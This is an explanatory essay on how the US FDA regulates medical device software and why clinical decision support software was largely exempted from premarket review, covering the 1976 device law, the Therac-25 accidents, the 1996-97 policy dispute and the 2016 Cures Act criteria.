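# Clinical AI and the FDA: why decision software escaped device review, and whether medicine needs a stricter gate

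## How the FDA decides what may be sold as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates food, medicines and medical devices, which range from tongue depressors to programmable pacemakers and include a good deal of software. The FDA examines many devices before they may be sold, a step it calls premarket review. Only some of the software that advises clinicians needs this review. A company must get the FDA's clearance to sell a program that judges whether a spot on a mammogram looks like cancer, but it may not need the FDA's permission to sell one that reads a patient's record and recommends a treatment, even though a bad recommendation can hurt a patient as badly as a misread scan.

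Some clinical decision support (CDS), which is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient, escaped device review partly because Congress exempted it in December 2016. The exemption removed this software from a system Congress had created forty years earlier. Before 1976 the FDA reviewed a device before sale only if it had classified the product as a drug, as it did with contact lenses and bone cement. By 1975 reports had linked the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, to at least 16 deaths, and in May 1976 Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) stresses that the new law relied mostly on rules that the FDA enforces after a product goes on sale. Only a small group of high-risk devices had to pass a thorough examination first.

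### What counts as a device

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, a device is an instrument, machine, implant or similar article intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. It must not work mainly through chemical action or by being metabolized, a condition that separates devices from drugs. The definition excludes "software functions excluded pursuant to section 360j(o)", the section that contains the 2016 exemption. A program that meets the terms of that exemption is not a device, and the company that sells it has none of a device maker's duties.

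Software that serves a medical purpose can be a device without being part of a physical machine, and regulators call it "software as a medical device." *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* (Watson, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) explains that the FDA handles such programs mainly through the routes it already used for physical devices of low to moderate risk.

Under this definition, whether a product is a device depends on its intended use, which is the purpose its maker gives it through claims and design. For example, a program that measures the area of a dark patch in a photograph would not be a device if a company sold it to geologists, but the same code would be a device if the company sold it to dermatologists with a brochure about melanoma. The company could not avoid device law just by leaving melanoma off the label, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning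 of intended uses* lets the FDA infer a firm's "objective intent" from advertising, spoken statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the firm distributes it. However, a maker's knowledge that doctors use a cleared device for another purpose does not by itself give the device a new intended use.

The FDA also separates intended use from the narrower "indications for use", which name the disease and the patients. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, whose intended use is to cut tissue and whose maker might add an indication for making incisions in the cornea. The distinction matters a lot for software because a program that sorts scans and a program that diagnoses from them can share most of their code.

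### Three classes of risk

The FDA has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes by risk. Elastic bandages are in class I, powered wheelchairs in class II and implantable pacemakers in class III. According to an FDA page for consumers, 47% of devices are in class I, 43% in class II and 10% in class III.

All three classes are subject to general controls. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, these include registering the factory and listing its products, following good manufacturing practice, reporting injuries and, where necessary, recalling the product. Most class I devices go on sale without premarket review, although FDA pages give different figures for the share, 95% on one and 74% on another. General controls are not enough to make the agency reasonably confident in a class II device, so it adds special controls, usually written for one type of device. These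 can cover labeling, performance standards, patient registries or the data that a maker must submit before sale. Class III devices need general controls and premarket approval.

The program that assesses a suspicious spot is a class II device, and its special controls are an example of what the FDA can require of software. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, a rule that the FDA published in January 2020, the maker must describe its algorithm and show that people who read scans do better with the program than without it. The test cases must include enough patients from important subgroups, and enough images from different types of equipment, to estimate performance for each. The label must warn users about situations in which the program may fail, such as poor image quality. If the treatment program falls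 under the 2016 exemption, the company selling it does not have to meet any of these requirements, or file the injury reports required of a powered wheelchair's maker.

### Three routes to market

Most devices that go through premarket review take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device that is or was lawfully on the market. According to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, FDA reviewers first check that the two devices have the same intended use. They then examine the technical differences to judge whether the new device is at least as safe and effective as the old one, and whether the differences raise new kinds of safety questions. If the answers are satisfactory, the FDA clears the device. Shapiro, who defends the route, estimated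 some years ago that 98% of devices that need review take it.

According to the FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices*, a maker may compare its device with a predicate that went on sale before May 28, 1976, when the agency did not yet review devices as such, or with one that has since left the market. In practice, almost all makers choose a device that the FDA cleared recently. But that device was usually cleared by comparison with another, so the chain behind a new product can be long, and a weak early decision stays in it. This is one of the main criticisms of the route.

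A maker does not usually have to show that patients do better because of its device. The FDA acknowledges that only a small percentage of 510(k) submissions need clinical data. A 510(k) clearance means that a product compares well with one already sold, so if nobody ever tested whether the earlier product helped patients, clearance does not show that the later one does. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012) forbids companies to treat clearance as an endorsement, and states that a finding of equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval of the device".

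People disagree about how far 510(k) clearance is a judgment about safety. In 1996 the Supreme Court described the process as "focused on equivalence, not safety". The lawyer-blogger Bexis (2017), who writes from the side of companies defending product lawsuits, quotes the line and argues that it fits the clearances of the 1980s at best. The FDA holds that a device equivalent to a safe and effective one is itself safe and effective, which is reasonable to the extent that the predicate really is. Watson and colleagues, who included employees of the app maker Pear Therapeutics, go further and describe clinical data as a normal part of a 510(k). Special controls often do require clinical data for the apps they write about, which treat conditions such as addiction, but this is not true of 510(k)s in general. The maker of the cancer-reading software has to run a study with human readers, but the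 study measures how accurately they read, not what happens to the patients afterwards.

A new kind of device has no predicate, so under the 1976 law it lands in class III automatically, even if its risk is modest. The maker can request De Novo classification to move it to a lower class. The request argues that general controls, alone or with special controls, are enough to keep the device reasonably safe and effective, and it sets out the probable benefits and risks. The evidence includes laboratory testing and, in the wording of the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, clinical data "if applicable". The FDA therefore weighs the product's benefits against its risks, which it does not do directly in a 510(k) review, but the process leaves open how much of the evidence must come from patients. The agency aims to decide within 150 review days. If it grants the request, it writes a new classification,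 usually with special controls, and the device can serve as a predicate for later products. The controls set in that first case become the standard for the whole type, and competitors are spared much of the work. If the FDA declines the request, the device stays in class III and the maker may not sell it.

Premarket approval (PMA) is the most demanding route and the normal one for class III devices. The maker has to supply what the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* calls "valid scientific evidence" that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, and cannot rely on a predicate. The application contains laboratory studies and a section on clinical investigations, which includes study protocols, complications, device failures and tables of data from every subject. PMA is the only one of the three routes where evidence from patients is normally expected. By Shapiro's estimate, PMA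 and a related route for rare diseases together account for about 2% of products.

### Guidance, discretion and the doctor's own judgment

The statute and regulations leave many questions about software unanswered. The FDA addresses them in guidance documents, which explain how it interprets the law and what it plans to do. Guidance is not binding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good guidance practices* (2019), a company may take another approach if it satisfies the law, and FDA staff may depart from guidance only with good reason and a supervisor's agreement. For an important document, the agency normally publishes a draft, invites comments and then issues a final version, but it can skip the comments beforehand if it decides they are not feasible or appropriate. In practice, a company that ignores guidance takes a risk, because the agency that wrote it also decides whether to send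 a warning letter. The FDA can also revise guidance much faster than regulations, which has mattered a great deal for decision software.

Enforcement discretion is the FDA's announced choice not to enforce requirements that legally apply. In *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*, the FDA extends it to many programs that meet the definition of a device but pose minimal risk, such as those that help patients manage their own condition without suggesting a specific treatment and those that automate simple tasks for clinicians. The agency does not expect the makers of these programs to submit them for review or register them. Software covered by the 2016 exemption also goes on sale without review, but that exemption is an act of Congress and the FDA cannot withdraw it. A program under enforcement discretion remains a device, and according to the FDA's *Does Device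 Software Functions (DSF) and Mobile Medical Applications (MMA) Guidance Apply*, the agency does not intend to enforce the requirements "at this time".

The FDA's authority covers products but not the practice of medicine, which the states regulate by licensing doctors. Congress wrote this limit into the device law in 1997. According to the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), nothing in the law may interfere with a practitioner's authority to use "any legally marketed device" for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with the patient. A doctor may therefore use a cleared program on patients for whom the FDA never reviewed it. The company may not promote that use, and the FDA keeps its power to restrict how a device is sold and labeled. The agency can make a company prove how well its decision software performs and print a warning on the label, but it has no authority to make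 a physician read the warning or check the software's advice before acting on it.

### Machine-learning tools and how to read their accuracy

A machine-learning decision tool is a program that turns data about a patient into a score, a label or a recommendation using a rule that nobody wrote by hand. Developers collect past cases with known answers, such as scans from patients who did or did not turn out to have cancer. An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs closely match those answers. The program can do very well on these cases and badly on new ones, so a fair test needs separate data. A June 2026 FDA rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, requires that test data be independent of training data for programs that take measurements from medical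 images. (The plan in the title sets out, in advance, changes that the maker may later make without a new submission.)

Three measures of accuracy come up constantly in the evidence on these tools. Imagine a hospital that runs a program on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the illness that the program looks for. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the program flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the illness whom it correctly leaves alone. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the results look like this:

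| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A nurse who gets an alarm wants to know how likely it is that this patient is really ill. That is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right, and here it is 80 out of 170, or 47%. The program correctly raises no alarm for 90% of the patients who are not ill, but they outnumber the ill patients nine to one, so more than half of the alarms are false.

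Most tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed sick patients. One program can therefore have many pairs of sensitivity and specificity, and a company that quotes a single pair has already picked a threshold.

The positive predictive value also depends on how common the illness is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients are ill, the same program catches 8 of them and raises 99 false alarms among the other 990. Only 8 of the 107 alarms are right, about 7%, and staff answer roughly thirteen alarms for each ill patient they find. So even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a program can be useful on a ward where one patient in ten is ill and close to useless where it is one in a hundred. Sensitivity and specificity can also shift when a program moves to a hospital with different patients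 or scanners, which is the reason for external validation, testing a model on patients from places or times other than those it was built on.

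## 1976 to 2010: why early clinical software was left alone

The device law that Congress passed in 1976 does not mention software. It suits a manufacturer that designs an object, builds copies in a factory and ships them to hospitals. The law firm Mintz, in its *Coverage of FDA's AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop*, points out that some of the resulting duties fit software badly. The FDA's quality rules for device makers, for example, cover packaging, storage and handling. A maker must also consider whether each significant change to a cleared device needs a new clearance. This duty is workable for a machine that engineers redesign every few years, but awkward for code that a programmer can rewrite in an afternoon.

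The law's definition of a device was still broad enough to cover software. At a January 1996 workshop, Harvey Rudolph, the official in charge of software policy, said that much medical software is a component or accessory of some device and that the rest probably counts as a "contrivance", one of the words in that definition (FDA, 1996). Every device must meet all the requirements of the law unless a regulation exempts it. Rudolph said that applying these requirements rigorously to all medical software would be "a tremendous burden on both the Agency and on the medical community".

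In practice, whether the FDA reviewed software depended on its connection to a machine. Reviewers examined embedded software along with the machine that contained it, as they did from the 1970s with magnetic resonance scanners and the systems that program pacemakers. They also reviewed accessory software, such as a program that plans a radiation treatment and sets the machine to deliver it. They mostly did not review stand-alone programs that gave a doctor information or advice. A trade article, *FDA weighs policing electronic patient record* (1997), even told hospital managers that the law covered only embedded and accessory software. This fairly described what the agency did, though Rudolph read the statute differently.

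### The test of "competent human intervention"

The FDA set out its approach to software in a draft policy in 1987. According to Watson and colleagues, it released four groups of programs from registration, listing and premarket notification:

- general-purpose products
- programs that licensed practitioners made for use in their own practice
- programs for teaching and nonclinical research
- programs that gave an opportunity for "competent human intervention"

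A maker did have to notify the FDA before selling a program that left no room for such intervention, or one that was substantially equivalent to an existing product. Anything that fit none of these descriptions needed premarket approval. A 1989 draft, *FDA Policy for the Regulation of Computer Products*, repeated these terms. The agency never finalized either draft, but according to Watson and colleagues, it worked from them for almost 20 years.

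The exemption that mattered for decision support was based on human intervention, the idea that a competent professional could use clinical judgment to check a program's output before it affected anyone's health. Suppose a company sells an expert system, a program that applies rules based on specialists' knowledge. A doctor types in fever, a stiff neck and a rash, and the program lists possible diagnoses with meningitis at the top. The doctor can examine the patient again, order a test or ignore the list. Nothing happens to the patient until the doctor acts, so the company may sell the program without telling the FDA.

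Now suppose the company sells a program that runs a radiation therapy machine. An operator enters a prescription, and the program positions the machine's parts and turns on the beam. Nobody can check the program's output before it reaches the patient, because the output is the radiation itself. The company has to notify the FDA, and may have to apply for premarket approval if the FDA has never cleared anything equivalent.

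This test depends on where a program sits in the chain of events, not on the quality of its advice. An expert system with bad rules about meningitis would have received the same exemption as one with excellent rules. The test also requires only an opportunity to intervene, so a tired doctor who accepts the top item on every list still counts as a human check. Researchers have since run many experiments to measure how often doctors catch a program's errors.

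The FDA's own reviewers did not always trust the human check. Mark Massi, who worked on heart devices at the agency, told the 1996 workshop about machines that interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. He said reviewers would worry less about the algorithm's performance if a suitable physician read the recording after the machine. But general clinicians also used these machines, so reviewers routinely asked for performance statistics on every interpretation a machine could give. They rarely exempted stand-alone ECG packages.

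The agency was stricter still with programs that searched images for disease. In 1995 it approved two systems for rereading Pap smears, the slides used to screen for cervical cancer. Both went through premarket approval, even though the FDA limited them to slides that a person had already read under a microscope and judged normal. Rudolph put computer-aided diagnosis at the high-risk end of medical software. So a doctor's or technician's involvement did not excuse every program from review. The programs that escaped review mostly used facts from a record or typed in by a clinician, and did not analyze images, signals or specimens. Congress drew a similar line in 2016, when it exempted some decision support and adopted its own version of the human check.

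### What went wrong inside the machines

The best-known software accidents in medicine involved the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the kind that the draft policies would have sent to the FDA. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian government-owned company, made the machine, and hospitals installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, killing some and seriously injuring others.

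An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One person had written that software over several years, with very little documentation, and had reused routines from older models. In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors, assuming that extensive testing had reduced them. It estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number. After the accidents, investigators found one of the same programming errors in the Therac-20, where the hardware interlocks had kept it from injuring anyone.

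An operator sat at the console during every treatment but could not protect the patients, because the machine's radiation sensors could not handle so intense a beam and registered a low dose. Leveson and Turner argue that a manufacturer cannot leave checking to operators without giving them some means of detecting errors. The same is true of a program that only gives advice. A doctor can check a recommendation if there is another way to reach the answer, such as examining the patient or working through the reasons. Otherwise, the doctor can only decide whether to trust it.

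The accidents were also slow to come to light. The first known victim, a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician that the machine had burned her. The technician said this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver its electron beam without spreading it out, and the company's engineers said no. In February 1986 AECL assured a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose there was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. By then an Ontario clinic had reported an accident to AECL, and the Georgia patient had sued the company.

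The FDA declared the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine defective in May 1986. After another overdose in Yakima in January 1987, it asked the manufacturer, AECL, to recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment. In an internal memo that February, an FDA division director wrote that his center could not possibly find every way the software might fail. The eventual repair therefore included a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level. The agency classed the recall as its most serious kind.

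The FDA found failures like the Therac-25's across the industry. In October 1996, in commentary on its new quality rules, it described a study of software-related recalls from fiscal 1983 to fiscal 1991. The study found that over 90% of software-related device failures came from design errors, generally because the maker had not validated the software before routine production. Software does not wear out and each copy is the same, so a fault is usually present in the first unit sold, and inspecting the factory will not find it. The finding is good evidence for testing software before sale. But the study covered only recalls, so it does not show how often software failed, and it was unlikely to include advisory programs whose makers had never registered with the agency.

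The FDA did write more rules for embedded software, but it gave hospitals no similar help with buying diagnostic expert systems. Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA issues software guidance* (1991) reported a draft guideline on good manufacturing practice for all computerized devices, including CT scanners. That year the agency also issued guidance for its own reviewers on computer-controlled devices in the 510(k) process. Reviewers had to judge the "level of concern", meaning how badly the device could hurt a patient or operator through hidden faults, design flaws or ordinary use. In a December notice, the FDA (1996) acknowledged that this step had confused both its reviewers and the companies, and offered a new draft.

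### The dispute of 1996 and 1997

In 1996 the FDA tried to settle what it would do about stand-alone programs. In MDDI's *Roadblocks on the Medical Superhighway*, an article in a device-industry magazine, the FDA official Tom Shope said that the agency recognized it had to decide how to regulate decision support software. Rudolph's plan was to rank programs by the harm that a failure could do, and then to write regulations exempting the less dangerous ones. He listed six criteria:

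- how serious the disease is
- how quickly the clinician has to use the information
- whether the advice agrees with accepted medical practice
- how the program presents its data
- whether it makes recommendations for individual patients or for groups
- how clear its algorithm is

Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA to hold medical software hearing* (1996) announced a public workshop for September 3 and 4, which the FDA organized with the National Library of Medicine.

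Hospital managers heard a more alarming account from *FDA considers a move to regulate hospital patient information software* (1997), which reported that the agency was considering whether to treat patient information systems as devices. The article suggested that electronic records, and possibly billing and prescribing programs, would need the kind of approval that new drugs face. This was an exaggeration, since most devices that need review go through the far lighter 510(k) process, and an FDA spokeswoman said that the agency could still choose to do nothing. But vendors and hospitals had some reason to worry. Hundreds of hospitals had written their own software, and the agency had not decided whether to exempt these programs as it exempted those that doctors wrote for their own practices, although Rudolph said that it would like to.

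They also had the precedent of blood bank software in mind. In the 1980s some blood banks accidentally released tainted blood, partly because of software errors, and the FDA began to regulate their programs. Ed Larsen, a consultant to the Center for Healthcare Information Management, said the regulation had "basically stopped the industry in its tracks" and that more than half of the companies had gone out of business. The Center took the software industry's side, and other things may have driven those companies out. Larsen's example also supports the case for regulation, because these programs only kept records and controlled no machine, yet their errors contributed to a serious safety failure.

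A coalition of health organizations formed quickly to oppose the FDA. Linda Kloss of the American Health Information Management Association argued that a company would have to repeat the approval process after every major modification, which would hold back computerized patient records just as policymakers were trying to encourage them. Carla Smith, who ran Larsen's client organization, said it was often impossible to tell a hospital system's clinical functions from its administrative ones.

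Randolph Miller, a professor at Vanderbilt University and a past president of the American Medical Informatics Association, questioned whether there was a problem. To the best of the coalition's knowledge, he said, "there haven't been any incidents of significance where medical software has hurt patients". He added that there was plenty of documentation of computers preventing serious harm. Miller must have meant records and advisory programs, because Leveson and Turner had published their account of the Therac-25 accidents four years earlier. His position was also less absolute than the coverage suggested. He said a reasonable classification with sensible exemptions "wouldn't have much impact", but he feared a broad definition that could destroy large parts of the industry.

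The opponents were mostly defending electronic records, and some thought software that gave advice was a different matter. Harv Mayerowicz ran a company that sold electronic clinical pathways, step-by-step plans for a patient's care. He wanted his own kind of product exempt as long as hospital staff had written the pathway. But if a program used its own "internal intelligence" to tell users what care to provide, he said, that was clearly an issue for the FDA. Kloss conceded that the field had no standards for judging software, and asked whether hospitals should just rely on what vendors told them.

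The coalition set out its formal alternative in late 1997, in *Recommendations for Responsible Monitoring and Regulation of Clinical Software Systems* (Miller and Gardner, 1997). Miller and Gardner proposed four categories of risk, each with a matching level of monitoring and regulation. Hospitals would oversee most clinical software, and vendors would adopt a code of good business practices. The FDA would exempt most systems and concentrate on those that posed the highest clinical risk and left little opportunity for competent human intervention, which was the agency's own test from 1987. Miller and Gardner argued that the FDA's budget was too small for it to regulate many systems effectively. The American College of Physicians, the American Nurses Association and Smith's Center for Healthcare Information Management were among the organizations that helped with the proposal or endorsed it.

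At least some institutions reviewed their own clinical software. *An institution-based process to ensure clinical software quality* (Abookire, Teich and Bates, 1999) described a regular review that covered whether the specification was clinically correct, whether the code was technically correct, what problems had come up and how staff maintained the program. These are the right things to check, but an institution needs people who can check them, and other hospitals won't learn of a fault that one hospital finds unless somebody tells them.

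### The end of the draft policy

In May 1997 Rudolph hoped that the agency would be able to say something "within the next few months", but it never issued a general policy on software. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) explains that after 1989 software products grew exponentially in number and became more varied and complex, until the draft no longer dealt adequately with all the issues. The agency withdrew the draft in 2005. According to Scrip's *US FDA readies to put fingerprints on mobile medical apps*, regulators had decided that writing one policy for such a fast-changing technology was impractical.

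The FDA went on classifying particular types of software one at a time instead. In its guidance on software validation, it told makers how to test programs but warned that the document "does not specifically identify which software is or is not regulated". From 2005, a company that sold a diagnostic expert system no longer had even a draft exemption to cite. On Rudolph's reading of the law, its product was a device, and it stayed on the market without review mainly because the FDA had not asked for one.

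### Which reasons rested on evidence

The most influential policy argument for leaving advisory software alone was based on the assumption that a clinician would check its output. When FDA officials and their opponents debated the matter publicly in 1996 and 1997, neither side cited any measurement of how often clinicians noticed a program's mistakes. The agency's own ECG reviewers did not rely on this check when a general clinician might be reading the ECG.

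Software did change fast, so a review designed for hardware would have been slow and expensive for it, but that doesn't show that software is safe without review. AECL's repairs to single faults did not make the Therac-25 safe, and Leveson and Turner concluded that "there is always another software bug". A company that changes its program every month has more chances to introduce one.

Larsen argued that the FDA had no jurisdiction over programs that hospitals wrote for themselves, because such programs never enter interstate commerce and the FDA does not regulate what doctors do. He may have been right about the law, but a dosing program with a wrong formula is as dangerous when a hospital writes it as when a vendor does. The FDA said that in-house programs had raised consumer-protection concerns.

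The free-speech argument was also a legal one. A law review article, *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), notes that some kinds of software arguably never fell under the FDA, either because they do not fit the definition of a device or because the First Amendment limits how far the government may regulate software. The argument is strongest for what the FDA has called "library functions". *Genetic database software as medical devices* (Thorogood, Touré and colleagues, 2018) explains that these are the storage, retrieval and spreading of information that textbooks and journals used to handle, and that FDA guidance has long treated them as unregulated. The argument seems weaker for a program that calculates a dose from one patient's results, which is less like publishing a book. Either way, the question is one for courts, since studies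 of patients could not settle it.

The FDA's limited resources were a better reason than most of these. Rudolph and the coalition disagreed about much, but both thought the agency could not review everything.

The remaining reason, Miller's claim that nobody knew of any significant harm, was the only one that directly concerned what had happened to patients. Its value depends on whether anyone would have known of such harm. The FDA's final rule on reporting device injuries, which covered both manufacturers and facilities such as hospitals, took effect only on July 31, 1996, about five weeks before the September workshop. Under the draft policy, the makers of exempt programs did not have to register or list their products, so the agency had no list of who sold them or where they were used.

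Reports of harm could arrive slowly even when the injury was obvious, as they did with the Therac-25. The patients had burns, the product was a large machine under FDA regulation, and one victim sued within months. Yet AECL did not file its accident report with the FDA until April 15, 1986, more than ten months after the overdose in Marietta. Bad advice from a program is much harder to spot. If an expert system leaves meningitis off its list and the doctor sends the patient home, the mistake is recorded as the doctor's missed diagnosis. The software was exempted on the grounds that a competent person stands between it and the patient, and the same reasoning made it natural to blame that person for the mistake.

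So the lack of known cases was weak evidence. It counts somewhat against the idea that advisory programs were dramatically hurting large numbers of patients, since doctors and lawyers would probably have noticed. But it could not rule out that busy clinicians were accepting wrong suggestions at an ordinary rate. The FDA could not contradict Miller either. Rudolph's six criteria described how a program might do harm, but he presented no cases in which an advisory program had done any.

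## 2011 to 2016: Congress takes decision support out of the device definition

After 2005 the FDA had no general policy on software, which soon became awkward as smartphones spread. In July 2011 the agency published a draft guidance on mobile medical apps. Much of it dealt with apps that control a medical device or turn a phone into one, for example by reading an attached heart sensor. But the draft also counted some purely advisory apps as devices. An app that calculated a diagnosis or recommended a treatment from patient facts typed in by a doctor could need review. Doctors had long done such calculations with printed tables and pocket calculators.

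The FDA said it would deal with decision support separately, but it had not published even a draft before Congress acted. The lawyers Shapiro and Newberger (2017) point out in *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation* that the February 2015 version of the app guidance still treated an app as a device if it analyzed a particular patient's data and recommended a diagnosis or treatment. They took this as a sign that the FDA meant to regulate decision support, though they acknowledged that a separate guidance might have softened the position.

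In 2013, the FDA and regulators from other countries agreed on a definition of "software as a medical device" broad enough to cover programs on phones and in the cloud. The definition did not change American law. But in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, the law professors Barbara Evans and Pilar Ossorio describe an industry alarmed that the FDA might be starting a broad program to regulate such software, and ready to take the matter to Congress.

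### From two bills to section 3060

IBM and athenahealth, a seller of electronic health records, backed legislation. IBM was selling its Watson system to hospitals as an adviser on cancer treatment. In October 2013 Representative Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the SOFTWARE Act with sponsors from both parties. Her bill sorted health software into categories and would have left the FDA regulating little more than programs that act directly on the body or tell patients how to treat themselves without a clinician. In December 2014 Senators Michael Bennet, a Democrat, and Orrin Hatch, a Republican, introduced the MEDTECH Act, which listed kinds of software that would no longer count as devices.

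The House put a version of Blackburn's bill into the 21st Century Cures Act that it passed in July 2015. Section 3060 of the final Act, which President Obama signed on December 13, 2016, followed the Senate bill's approach instead. The Act also funded medical research and opioid treatment and changed how the FDA reviews drugs, so few members were likely to vote against it over a few pages on software. It passed with overwhelming support.

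Supporters of section 3060 mostly objected to delay. Blackburn told the House on November 30, 2016 that putting medical software through FDA approval would "slow down access to the marketplace for patients". The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, a group of developers, complained more about uncertainty. Shah (2017), in *The Oversimplification of Deregulation*, quotes its warning that vague rules would probably keep "powerful and potentially life-saving" tools away from clinicians. Shah opposed the exemption but agreed that the FDA had caused confusion, because it had said it would regulate high-risk but not low-risk decision support and had not explained which was which.

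Representative Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, objected on the House floor to removing categories of medical software from FDA oversight. He warned that the agency would find it difficult to bring software that supports or sustains human life back under its authority. Shah made a fuller case the following year. She argued that rapid innovation brings mistakes in design, coding and installation, that doctors learn to ignore programs that warn too often, and that nobody would be responsible for checking the accuracy of algorithms built from large datasets. She also doubted that the exemption would help innovation, since companies would have little reason to share their algorithms. She proposed minimum safety standards for decision support and a period of exclusive rights for companies that submitted their programs for approval.

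The complaint about uncertainty was fair, but it supported a clear rule, not necessarily an exemption. Congress could have ordered the FDA to publish the guidance it kept promising, though a statutory exemption gave companies more permanence than guidance could.

### Five kinds of software

Under section 3060, which now appears in the U.S. Code as section 360j(o), a software function is not a device if its purpose is one of the following:

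- running a health care facility, including billing, scheduling and laboratory workflow
- encouraging a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to diagnosing or treating a disease
- keeping electronic patient records, without interpreting them to diagnose or treat
- storing, transferring or displaying test results and device data, without interpreting them
- giving certain kinds of decision support to health professionals

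The first four mostly wrote existing practice into law. The FDA had already announced that it would not enforce device requirements for most of this software, and some of it, such as billing programs, had probably never been a device. Companies that sold laboratory information systems did benefit, because the FDA had held them to its quality rules until then.

The exclusions apply to functions, not whole products. If one product stores records and reads mammograms, the FDA may regulate only the mammogram-reading function, although it may consider how the record storage affects that function. Congress also kept the FDA's authority over software used in making and transfusing blood products, which the agency had begun to regulate after the blood bank failures of the 1980s.

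### The four criteria for decision support

The FDA breaks the exclusion for decision support into four criteria. A program that meets all four is non-device clinical decision support (CDS), which the FDA does not review.

| | Words of the statute | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not "intended to acquire, process, or analyze a medical image or a signal" | The program does not work on scans, on the raw output of laboratory tests, or on patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors. |
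| 2 | "displaying, analyzing, or printing medical information about a patient or other medical information" | It works with the kind of information found in a patient's record, a medical journal or a clinical guideline. |
| 3 | "supporting or providing recommendations to a health care professional" | It advises a clinician, not a patient, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. |
| 4 | "enabling such health care professional to independently review the basis for such recommendations" | The clinician can see the reasons for the advice and is not meant to "rely primarily" on it. |

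The first criterion keeps software that reads medical images under FDA oversight. A program that looks for tumors on a CT scan also gives advice to a doctor, so without this clause its maker could have argued that it was exempt. The statute does not define the word "pattern", however, which leaves some programs in doubt. A laboratory analyzer turns a blood sample into a signal and the signal into a number, which goes into the patient's record. A program that processes the signal is plainly not exempt, but one that tracks the number from day to day may or may not be analyzing a pattern.

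"Medical information" has no definition either. Evans (2024), in *FDA Regulation of Physicians' Professional Speech*, argues that the phrase has its everyday meaning and so includes images, test results and everything else doctors use to make decisions. The FDA adopted a much narrower meaning in its 2022 guidance.

The third criterion excludes software for patients, however simple. But it is not obvious whether a bare probability, such as a 30% chance of a complication, is a "recommendation", or whether a program that offers a single course of action is recommending it or dictating it. The FDA took a stricter view of single answers in 2022 than it does in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

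The fourth criterion is central to the exemption and is also its vaguest part. Under the FDA's 1987 draft policy, it was enough that a competent person had a chance to intervene. Congress now wanted that person to be able to see the reasons for the software's advice as well. Shapiro and Newberger thought this could not mean understanding the code, and that links to the relevant studies or guidelines might often be enough. They were less sure what a company should show if its program worked out its advice from large numbers of hospital records, or used complicated statistics to give that advice a level of confidence.

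They also noticed that a program could come closer to being a device because it was used where it helped most. Decision support can give an ordinary doctor the judgment of the best specialists, but that doctor is likely to rely on it more heavily than a specialist would.

### Four tools

Suppose a doctor is about to prescribe penicillin, and a program warns that the patient's record lists a penicillin allergy. The program meets all four criteria because it reads information in the record, does not process images or signals, advises a professional, and includes the reason in the warning. Evans and Ossorio suspect that an alert this simple is closer to record-keeping than to decision support, but nobody seriously thinks it is a device. The case hardly changes if the program also checks new prescriptions against the interactions listed on drug labels, since the doctor can look up the label.

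A program that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram analyzes a medical image, so it fails the first criterion and remains a device, even if it explains every mark and the radiologist checks them all. The distinction may look arbitrary to a radiologist. Under the 2026 guidance, the National Law Review reports, a program that proposes a diagnosis from the radiologist's written findings can be exempt, as long as it does not analyze the image itself.

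A risk score is harder to classify. A program might use a hospital patient's age, diagnoses, blood pressures and laboratory results to estimate the chance of a serious complication after surgery. Whether it passes the first criterion depends on whether a series of blood pressures is a "pattern", and whether it passes the third depends on whether an estimate of risk is a recommendation. Some legislators thought that such programs should be exempt. The Senate health committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024) gives the use of records to estimate the risk of complications as an example of helpful decision support, and complains that the FDA's 2022 guidance threatened it. But the letter was written more than seven years after the Act, so it is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2016.

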